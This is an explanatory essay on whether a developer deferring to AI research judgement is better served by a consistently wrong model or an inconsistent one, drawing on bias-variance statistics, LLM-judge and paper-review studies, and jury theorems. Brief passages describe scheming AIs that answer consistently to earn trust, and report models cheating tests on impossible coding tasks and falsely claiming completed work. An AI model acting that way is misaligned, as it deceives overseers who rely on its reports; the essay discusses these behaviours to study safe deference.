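# Consistently wrong or inconsistent: which AI research judgement is safer to rely on

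## Relying on an AI's research judgement when its answers cannot be checked

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. AI companies already use AI systems for part of this work, and several researchers have proposed handing over most of it, because human researchers are scarce and slow compared with the systems they study. Some of the output is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Much of the rest is judgement about what an experiment shows or what to work on next. A developer who acts on such a judgement without being able to check it independently is deferring to the AI.

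A model can be wrong by giving the same mistaken answer every time, or by giving answers that vary each time it is asked, since language models generate text partly at random. People disagree about which kind of error is safer for someone who relies on the model. They cannot settle this just by looking at the answers, because in the cases that matter most nobody knows the right answer.

### What deferring involves

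Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out the plan in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). By deferring he means having AIs do virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing risks from outside the project, and making strategic decisions. He expects that avoiding this will become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible as systems improve. He writes that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. But he thinks that for a developer with very little time, full deference to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires is probably the best strategy, though he doesn't argue for this claim. He hopes, in part, that the first such AIs would improve the judgement of their successors, so the first ones need not be perfect.

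Greenblatt uses "full deference" to mean that the developer uses and trusts the AI for everything and has no control, meaning no safeguards that would hold if the AI were working against the developer. Both trust and control come in degrees. Under partial deference, a developer might keep weak control that guards against some kinds of misbehaviour, and trust the AI in a few domains where checking is hard while humans keep doing the work in others. For example, if the AIs were trustworthy on everything except strategy, humans could make the strategic choices until later AIs could take them over.

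A developer can also defer task by task, which Greenblatt expects to matter well before full deference does. The developer trusts the AI's final output on some tasks but not others, and will probably still restrict what the AI can do while it works. For example, a laboratory might let a model choose which of forty proposed experiments to run, but confine it to a sealed computer while it chooses. This keeps the laboratory secure but doesn't protect it from a bad choice of experiments, because it has deferred to the model completely on that choice.

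Joe Carlsmith uses a related term, "hand-off", for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes this from having AIs that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. People could still supervise such AIs by reading their output as it arrives and stepping in only when they notice a problem. This catches just the problems people can notice, so it comes close to deference on judgements they cannot assess.

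*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes a long-running philosophical debate about how an authority's word should affect a person's own reasons and applies it to AI. On the view called preemptionism, the output of a reliable system replaces the user's own reasons. If the system outperforms the user, mixing in the user's opinion risks making the result less accurate. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output is added to the user's own reasons and carries great weight among them. The user should still hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, or if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors. This is sensible advice, but both views start from a system with an established record.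 Systems usually have little record on questions of research judgement, and a user who cannot check individual answers will have trouble noticing a recurring error.

This discussion leaves out one large danger, scheming. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers handle scheming separately, along with other things that would make tests of behaviour misleading, such as tampering with the training data or a model behaving differently because it is obviously in a test. This is a significant assumption, because he thinks most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from schemers. On the default path, though, he puts somewhat more of the risk on AIs that simply lack the alignment, wisdom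 or competence for the job than on schemers.

This also depends on assuming that the AI is not scheming. A schemer gives wrong answers to serve its own goals, so it could answer consistently for as long as that earned trust, and the pattern of its past errors would be a poor guide to the next one.

AI systems also often fail without scheming. In another essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports that they often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues collect figures from the developers' own documents showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples (individual answers drawn from the model). The 29% rate could reflect either consistent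 error or scatter. The model might make the false claim every time on 29% of the tasks and never on the others, which would be consistent error, or it might make it in 29% of the attempts at every task, which would be scatter.

### Research views and fuzzy tasks

A research view is a model's answer to a question of research judgement. One such question is whether a model's good score on an honesty test helps predict if it will deceive people in deployment. Another is how much an experiment on a model organism, a small model that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw, should count when they assess a larger model that nobody trained that way. A research view can also be about what to do next, such as which of several directions should get the computing budget.

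Questions like these feed into what Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next model is safe, but all ten rest on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident. Deciding how much the tenth paper adds to the other nine is itself a research judgement, and nobody can look up the answer.

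The same group borrows a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as drawing conclusions from a research paper, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well.

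People can supervise AI on some fuzzy tasks. Most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down the rule they are using, so they can supervise a model that sorts photographs. Supervision is harder on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is itself systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and then special relativity in 1905 dislodged it. Even eminent physicists in 1880 would presumably have marked a correct AI answer about the aether as wrong.

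Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, and some is normal science, with hypotheses that make testable predictions. The rest is conceptual research, where people have little to rely on except thinking about it. He considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker there. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is correspondingly optimistic about automating that part.

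In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike concedes that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas, and that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

The time a judgement takes is a poor measure of its importance. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and commit a team for half a year. Measurements also depend on judgement. Leike says the best available alignment metric comes from automated auditing, though he calls it very imperfect. One AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, and a second AI scores the transcript. A laboratory that relies on this metric is relying partly on the second AI's opinion of what counts as misbehaviour. Bowkis and colleagues find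 that apparently well-defined work also requires judgement. An agent that hunts for flaws in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and which findings to present.

### Why the right answer is missing when the decision falls due

A judgement's fuzziness would matter less if people could soon find out whether the judgement was right. In an earlier talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described the problem as one where the truth exists but the people supervising the AI usually don't see it and have to build proxies for it. One of his examples was the question "What is good alignment research?"

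Sometimes an answer cannot be checked because checking it would be dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving an untested drug to a patient is very informative but could kill the patient. A petri dish test is safe, but it may not show what would happen in a body. Griffin claims that research on making AI more capable mostly avoids this trade-off. Even if nobody can tell in advance whether an idea for a better model is good, researchers can eventually see whether it improves benchmark scores, and testing it does little harm. Alignment has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. The safe substitutes are also suspect, since a system trained on human evaluations may learn to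 produce work that only looks good to the evaluators. Bowkis and colleagues build on this to argue that automated research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects before deployment.

Sometimes an AI's answer can be checked, but not soon enough. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty in testing AIs for deference is that in some domains checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it. If a fast AI completes in weeks a conceptual project that would have taken people several years, the relevant people may need many months, or years, to verify it. A developer under pressure has to act before they finish. In areas such as philosophy, waiting might not help, because he sees no way to get a highly accurate answer by putting in more effort.

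Most of the questions above have a right answer, but the developer has to decide without knowing it. For example, the honesty test either does or does not predict deception in deployment.

### Two models with the same error

Suppose a developer asks an AI to score how risky a proposed model is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The true score is 58, but the developer does not know that. Of the two AIs available, the steady model gives a score of 45 every time. The scattered model gives scores that average 58 with a standard deviation of 13, so a typical score is roughly 13 points too high or too low.

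Bias, or consistent error, is the gap between a model's average answer and the right answer. It remains no matter how many times the developer asks the question. Noise, or scatter, is the spread of a model's answers around their average when the substance of the question stays the same. The steady model has no noise but a bias of −13, meaning that it understates the risk. The scattered model has noise but no bias.

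To put both on one scale, take the distance between a reading and the truth, square it, and average over many readings. This is the mean squared error, and it splits exactly into two parts. Write *x* for a single reading, *m* for the model's average reading, *t* for the true score, and E for the average over readings:

$$E[(x-t)^2] = (m-t)^2 + E[(x-m)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the bias squared, and the second is the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The equation follows from writing *x* − *t* as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term, 2(*m* − *t*)(*x* − *m*), averages to zero because deviations above the average cancel deviations below it.

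| | Steady model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 45 | 58 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 13 |
| Bias squared | (45 − 58)² = 169 | (58 − 58)² = 0 |
| Variance | 0² = 0 | 13² = 169 |
| Mean squared error | 169 | 169 |

The two models are therefore equally bad on a single reading, provided the errors are squared. If the scattered readings follow a bell curve, they miss the truth by only about 10 points on average, compared with 13 for the steady model, but roughly one in eight misses by more than 20, which the steady model never does. The developer also could not tell from a single reading of 45 which model had produced it, since 45 is an ordinary result for the scattered model too.

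The equation is standard in statistics, where the scatter usually comes from retraining a predictor under different conditions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead applies it to one fixed model queried many times, which is the situation of someone deferring to a particular AI. The textbook version has a third term, irreducible noise, for randomness in the right answer itself. The paper sets that term to zero, as the example does, and "noise" here always means scatter in the model's answers.

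Bias and variance also apply to views that are not numbers. If the question is which of four directions to pursue, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong direction, and variance is a tendency to switch among the four.

Bias can only be defined against a target, as Hägele and colleagues point out. When they asked models open-ended safety questions, they could report how much the answers varied but had no well-defined bias to report. The developer with the risk score is not much better off, because a true score exists but nobody can supply it. Asking again a few times will reveal the scattered model's noise, but no amount of repetition will reveal that the steady model is off by 13 points, because that requires knowing that the true score is 58.

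The argument for relying on an inconsistent model is that a developer can remove most of its error by averaging many answers, while the argument for a consistently wrong one is that its error can be predicted and corrected.

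## How much of a model's error is consistent and how much is scatter

Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on what changes between the times a developer asks the same question. The developer might send an identical prompt, reword it, list the options in a different order, or ask in the middle of a long conversation instead of at the start of a new one. The model's supplier might also replace it with a newer version. Anything that stays fixed each time pushes every answer the same way, so its effect counts as bias.

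### How a wording effect turns from bias into noise

Suppose the true risk score of a proposed model is again 58, and one AI does all the scoring. The developer has four ways of phrasing the same request. Under any one phrasing, the AI's readings have a standard deviation of 3, but each phrasing shifts their average.

| Phrasing | Average reading | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
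| A | 50 | 64 | 9 | 73 |
| B | 54 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| C | 62 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| D | 66 | 64 | 9 | 73 |
| One of the four at random each time | 58 | 0 | 49 | 49 |

The variance in the last row is 9 from sampling plus 40, the average of the four squared wording effects. A developer who always uses phrasing A will get readings close to 50, nearly all between 44 and 56, however often they ask. The true score lies outside that range, even though the readings look precise. If the developer picks a phrasing at random each time, the wording effects become part of the scatter, and the average of many readings approaches 58.

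The four phrasings have an average mean squared error of 49, and so does the random mixture, so rewording doesn't make a single reading any better on average. It turns some of the consistent error into scatter, which averaging can remove. The wording effects in this example also happen to cancel out. If the four averages had centred on 52, a bias of −6 would have remained after any amount of rewording.

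Most developers write one prompt and keep it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when a model scores other models' answers, each deployment uses one wording of the scoring instruction and inherits whatever error comes with that wording. The effect of changing a prompt can also easily be mistaken for inconsistency in the model. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), a study of AI ratings of peer reviews, reports a kappa of only 0.09 in an early stability check, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure turned out to come from a change in the prompt between versions, and didn't reflect how the rater behaved when the prompt stayed the same.

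### Two AI judges, each asked fifty times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured several of these sources of variation in one experiment. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics. Each model decided 50 times which response in a pair was better, and separately scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

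On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. This scatter varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10, but each departed from its most common verdict more than 20% of the time on another 8. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task. The rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

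Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored the responses separately, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while a single score typically differed from its average by about 0.6 points. Some of the changes of verdict may therefore have occurred because the responses were close in quality. A developer choosing between two similarly promising research directions would likewise learn little from any single verdict.

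Yagubyan separates four layers of uncertainty:

- A judge can change its verdict when nothing else has changed.
- It can have a systematic preference, such as favouring whichever response comes first.
- Its verdict can depend on the protocol, meaning the wording of the prompt and the temperature setting.
- Another judge model might reach a different verdict.

For a developer who uses one model with one prompt, only the first of these is noise, and the others are part of the bias until the developer varies them. On ten of the tasks, Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The evidence that order matters is weaker. GPT-4o-mini preferred the response labelled as first on 21 of 29 tasks, but it had also written that response every time, so it may have been favouring its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

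A judge's individual verdicts agreed with its own majority 86% of the time, while the two judges' majorities agreed on 22 of 29 tasks, or 76%. These percentages aren't quite comparable, and the second is more worrying because Yagubyan first took the majority of 50 verdicts, which removes most of the scatter. The disagreement on the other seven tasks therefore mostly reflects lasting differences between the models, and at least one model must be consistently wrong wherever a right answer exists. But 29 tasks is a small sample, and both judges are now old models from the same company.

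Context seems to matter much less when a question has a clear factual answer. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues asked 20 short, mostly factual questions in three versions each, adding cues such as what the user hoped to hear or what other AIs had supposedly said. They sampled each version 20 times. On at least 17 of the 20 questions, each of the 16 OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested took the same position in all 60 answers. Research judgements are probably more like Yagubyan's difficult comparisons than like factual questions such as whether goldfish have three-second memories.

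### Why temperature zero hides scatter without removing error

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

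Suppose a model answers in one word which of two experiments to run, and gives the worse one a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of one, it is wrong six times in ten. At zero, it is wrong every time, and a developer who reruns the prompt will see perfect agreement. If the probability had been 0.4, the model would have been right every time at zero. In both cases, the developer can't tell from reruns at zero that the choice was close. Lowering the temperature to zero can therefore raise or lower the error, but any error that remains is bias.

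A standard reliability statistic can't detect consistent error. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a judge's scores didn't change between runs, so its reliability coefficient was 1.000. A judge that repeated the same wrong scores on every run would have looked equally stable. In a simulation from the same paper, a judge that was deterministic under any one phrasing had a reliability of 0.865 when the phrasing varied.

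Temperature zero doesn't always remove the visible scatter either. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at zero, the share of verdicts against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. He attributes the rest to how the provider's servers batch and round calculations. However, his protocol for these comparisons shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. If he kept the shuffling at temperature zero, a preference for one position would have looked like randomness.

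### Dividing the variance by the total error

These experiments measure how much answers vary, but not how much of the error comes from that variation. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure that share directly by dividing a model's variance by its total error, a ratio they call error-incoherence. In the earlier example, the steady model would score 0 and the scattered one 1, even though their total errors were equal, because the ratio describes the makeup of a model's error and not its size.

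The researchers tested models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on difficult science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-relevant attitudes such as willingness to accept disconnection. The researchers usually drew at least 30 samples for each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also put a different random set of worked examples in the prompt for each sample. Some of what they count as scatter therefore comes from changes in the input, and would have been bias for a developer who always used the same examples.

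Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. This held in every setting when the researchers grouped questions by how much the models wrote. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions a model took. Harder questions call for more reasoning, so the researchers also compared sampled responses to the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although their accuracy was similar.

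The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU overall. As size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy.

The researchers also built an artificial test, the synthetic optimiser. They trained small language models of different sizes to predict the next step of an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, here a stretched, bowl-shaped one. Each model then followed its own predictions from many starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias (consistent error) shrank much faster with size than variance (scatter).

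The researchers also tested ways to reduce the scatter. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. They also tried ensembling, which here meant averaging the answer probabilities from several samples. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change. The researchers note that ensembling is often impractical for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

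The method needs a known target, so nobody can apply it to most research views. The results may not carry over to those views either, because Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were not badly specified. When an objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the variance and the rest of the bias shrink. Training a model's research judgement on systematically flawed human ratings seems to be such a case. So even if the main result holds for science questions, models' errors about alignment research could be mostly consistent.

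### What the critics dispute

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning goes with more scatter, but questions whether this reflects anything about the models. On many questions, there may be a short plausible argument for only one or two of the options, but a long one for nearly any of them. Longer samples would then spread over more answers because of the question itself, even with difficulty held constant. Comparing samples of the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation is useful to someone deciding whether to ask again, whatever its cause. But it doesn't show that making a model think longer would make it less consistent, and the result for reasoning budgets slightly suggests the opposite.

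RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were as consistent as smaller ones, or more so, in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the balance depends on how a reader weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in a summary figure show a robust positive relationship. Those two settings are the synthetic optimiser and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither measures a working language model, so RobertM's reading seems closer to the evidence on scale. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence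 as inconsistent.

RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with a tiny error that is almost all variance would score close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. In another reply, the paper's authors agree that the word has caused confusion and suggest "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

Graham and colleagues went back to the raw data and worked out why the measure behaves this way. For multiple-choice questions on which each sample is a single letter, let *p*<sub>g</sub> be the share of samples that give the right answer and *p*<sub>m</sub> the share that give the model's most common answer. The measure for one question is then approximately

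$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{total error}} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model is wrong. A model that is right in 8 of 9 samples therefore scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 samples scores (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

This affects comparisons between small and large models. Suppose a weak model always gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and gets each of the others wrong in 10% of samples. Its variance is 50 × 0.10 = 5 and its total error is 55, so the ratio of variance to total error is about 0.09. A stronger model that gets each question wrong in 4% of samples has a variance of 4 and a total error of 4. Its ratio is 1, even though it makes far fewer errors and changes its answer less often.

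Graham and colleagues then applied four familiar measures to the same data, including how often two sampled answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three open-weight families. The original ratio is still useful because it measures how much of a model's remaining error more sampling could remove. But a rise in the ratio doesn't show that larger models contradict themselves more often.

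### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Hot Mess measurements on models released in 2026. The closest work is the main experiment by Graham and colleagues, who asked 16 chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, 175 questions 20 times each. A judge model then sorted the answers to each question into groups, separating answers that one honest speaker couldn't hold together. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers chose questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home, so that they would count only glaring contradictions. They don't claim to have shown that the models are coherent in general.

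*MortarBench* (2026) tested whether models repeat their errors, using mortgage application questions that each came with two different sets of documents. After an error with the first set, an error with the second was 3 times as likely for a Mistral model, 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times for Gemini. The study concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but these ratios don't establish that. A model that got every easy question right and guessed at random on the hard ones would show the same pattern, because its errors would all be on the hard questions.

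A repeated wrong answer is stronger evidence of consistent error when many wrong answers were possible. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow tangled paths in pictures and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Random guesses would hardly ever match. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) also reports coding agents that converged on the same wrong fix across runs. Results like these make it hard to defend a general claim that capable models' errors are mostly scatter, though the balance between consistent error and scatter changes with the task.

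### How stable AI reviews of research papers are

Few studies measure research judgement directly, and the closest evidence comes from reviews of finished papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, before it had made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

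For the four models that Guo ran twice on the main sample of 24 papers, the second run changed the accept-or-reject verdict on one to five papers. Changes to the prompt or to the software around the model shifted the share of accepted papers by up to 25 percentage points. The model version had a far larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers it reviewed in this sample, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Of the human reviewers' ratings on the same papers, 31% were a 3 or 4. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share accepted fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up.

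A laboratory that reran Opus 4.6 to check its reliability would have found it very consistent, but could not have told from those reruns that its successor would reject most of the same work. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap between the two versions, which was then 79 points.

Part of the change comes from the critiques the models write before rating a paper. Guo removed the scores from these critiques and had models rate the critiques alone. Replacing the older Opus version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points. The newer version listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper, and a separate model judged that the text supported a similar proportion of them, 83% against 87%. Both versions mostly found real faults, so they differed largely in how many they raised and how heavily they weighed them.

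The versions agreed more on which papers were stronger. On 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. Much of the difference between versions is therefore a shift in the standard each applies.

Studies of other models find more scatter from run to run. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts, and the rankings from different runs correlated at only 0.363. *Style over Substance?* (2026) repeated reviews of ten papers ten times each. The ratings for a single paper had a standard deviation of about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

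Averages over many papers can hide scatter in individual scores. In *Review Arcade* (2026), the models' average error against human scores barely changed between runs and changed much more between prompts. But for four open-weight models, 40.5% of papers got a different score in at least one of three runs. A laboratory that defers to a model on a single decision relies on one score, so the scatter isn't averaged out.

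These studies measured judgements of completed, written-up research. None measured how stable a model's judgements are when it chooses which of several ideas to pursue or predicts what an experiment will find, which is closer to what a laboratory would ask of an AI it deferred to.

### How often human committees disagree

Human judgement of research is also inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. The conference accepts only about a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5%. The researchers estimate that about half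 of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review process. A smaller experiment at NeurIPS in 2014 had a similar result.

*APRES* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing and revising papers, concludes that AI reviewers can be significantly more consistent than human peer review. Part of its evidence comes from running the same model twice, which is like asking one person twice, whereas the NeurIPS committees had different people. When the study compared models from different families, some pairs agreed less often than a random baseline.

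Comparing two versions of a model is fairer if each accepts the same share of papers, which removes the difference in standards. Guo calculated that if Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each accepted the 30% of papers it ranked highest, they would disagree on about 17% of papers, and each would accept roughly 72% of the papers that the other accepted. By this measure, the two versions agree more than the two NeurIPS committees did. Some of that agreement could consist of shared errors, because both versions come from the same company and product line.

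## Asking the same model many times

The steady and scattered models in the risk-score example are equally bad on a single reading, but a developer can take many readings and average them. The average of *n* independent readings from the scattered model has a standard deviation of 13/√*n*, which is 2.6 for 25 readings and 1.3 for 100. The steady model's average stays 13 points too low however many readings the developer takes.

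This is the main argument for preferring an inconsistent model to a consistently wrong one. It has four premises:

- The errors in different samples are independent, so they tend to cancel.
- The errors centre on the truth, so the right answer is what remains after they cancel.
- The developer can combine the answers into one.
- Asking again is cheap.

### Whether samples err independently

Let *σ*² be the variance of a single reading and ρ the error correlation between any two readings. The mean squared error of an average of *n* readings is then

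$$E[(\bar{x}-t)^2] = (m-t)^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

If ρ is zero, the second term is *σ*²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If ρ is 0.1, the term never falls below a tenth of *σ*², so a thousand readings reduce it less than ten independent ones would. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same limit for measuring a model's success rate, where repeated attempts are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. They take the formula from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers.

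Repeated samples from one model are nearly independent. Bay and Yearick analysed a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, attempted each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and the estimated correlation was about 0.0007. This is unsurprising, because each sample is a fresh random draw if the prompt is identical and the model can't see its earlier answers. The samples would no longer be independent if the developer kept asking within one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and repeat them.

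However, this independence doesn't protect the developer from errors that all the samples share because of their common training and prompt. Those errors are part of the bias, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise, that the errors centre on the truth.

Measuring how good a model is across many questions is different. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are harder than others. Bay and Yearick estimate this correlation at between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two sets of maths problems. Ten thousand attempts at each problem therefore measure average accuracy only about as well as two independent attempts would. A developer measuring the reliability of a model's judgement should spend the budget on more questions.

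### The jury theorem and self-consistency

For a choice between options, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. The mathematics dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the first jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its assumptions. There are two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that a majority of *n* voters is right, for odd *n*, is

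$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and the theorem shows that it rises with *n* and approaches 1. As the number of votes grows, the share of right votes settles near *p*, and a share above one half is a majority. By the same reasoning, if *p* is below one half, a large majority vote is almost certain to be wrong.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting over samples from a language model in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Their method, self-consistency, prompts a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, samples many responses, and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Self-consistency did better than taking the single most likely response on every reasoning task they tried, with all four of their models. The method suits questions where many lines of reasoning lead to the right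 answer and mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

With more than two possible answers, the vote converges on the most common answer, whether or not more than half the samples give it. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how fast. Let γ be the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up, and *A* the number of possible answers. After *K* samples, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

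$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two most common answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples. If a model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, the bound guarantees that the 60% answer has a 95% chance of being the most common after 150 samples, though in practice about 65 are enough. The bound holds even if the model's most common answer is wrong.

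### Three models that are each right 70% of the time

Suppose three models each answer a large set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion. Each gets 70% right when the developer asks every question once.

The fixed model always gives the same answer to a question, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions. The even model is right with probability 0.7 on every question. The split model is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 40%, which also averages 0.7. The table shows how often a majority vote is right.

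| Votes per question | Fixed model | Even model | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| 11 | 70.0% | 92.2% | 69.8% |
| 21 | 70.0% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| 101 | 70.0% | over 99.9% | 60.8% |
| No limit | 70% | 100% | 60% |

The even model behaves as expected from the averaging argument. The split model gains a little from three votes, because voting quickly removes its occasional mistakes on the easier questions. But on the other 40% of questions, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With 21 votes, the model is right on nearly all the easier questions but only 17% of the harder ones, so it does worse overall than with a single sample. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is most likely to give on each question, so it can hurt even a model that is right on average across questions.

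The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the problem as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Voters who share misleading evidence tend to be wrong together, so their votes are independent only when the circumstances are held fixed. But in some circumstances, voters are more often wrong than right. For a language model, the circumstances include the question. Samples are independent given the question, but on some questions most samples will be wrong.

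The entry also gives a weaker theorem, in which larger majorities are more reliable but never infallible. It requires that being right 40% of the time is no more common than being right 60% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of rates equally far from 50%. The split model breaks this condition because it is right 40% of the time on many questions and 60% on none.

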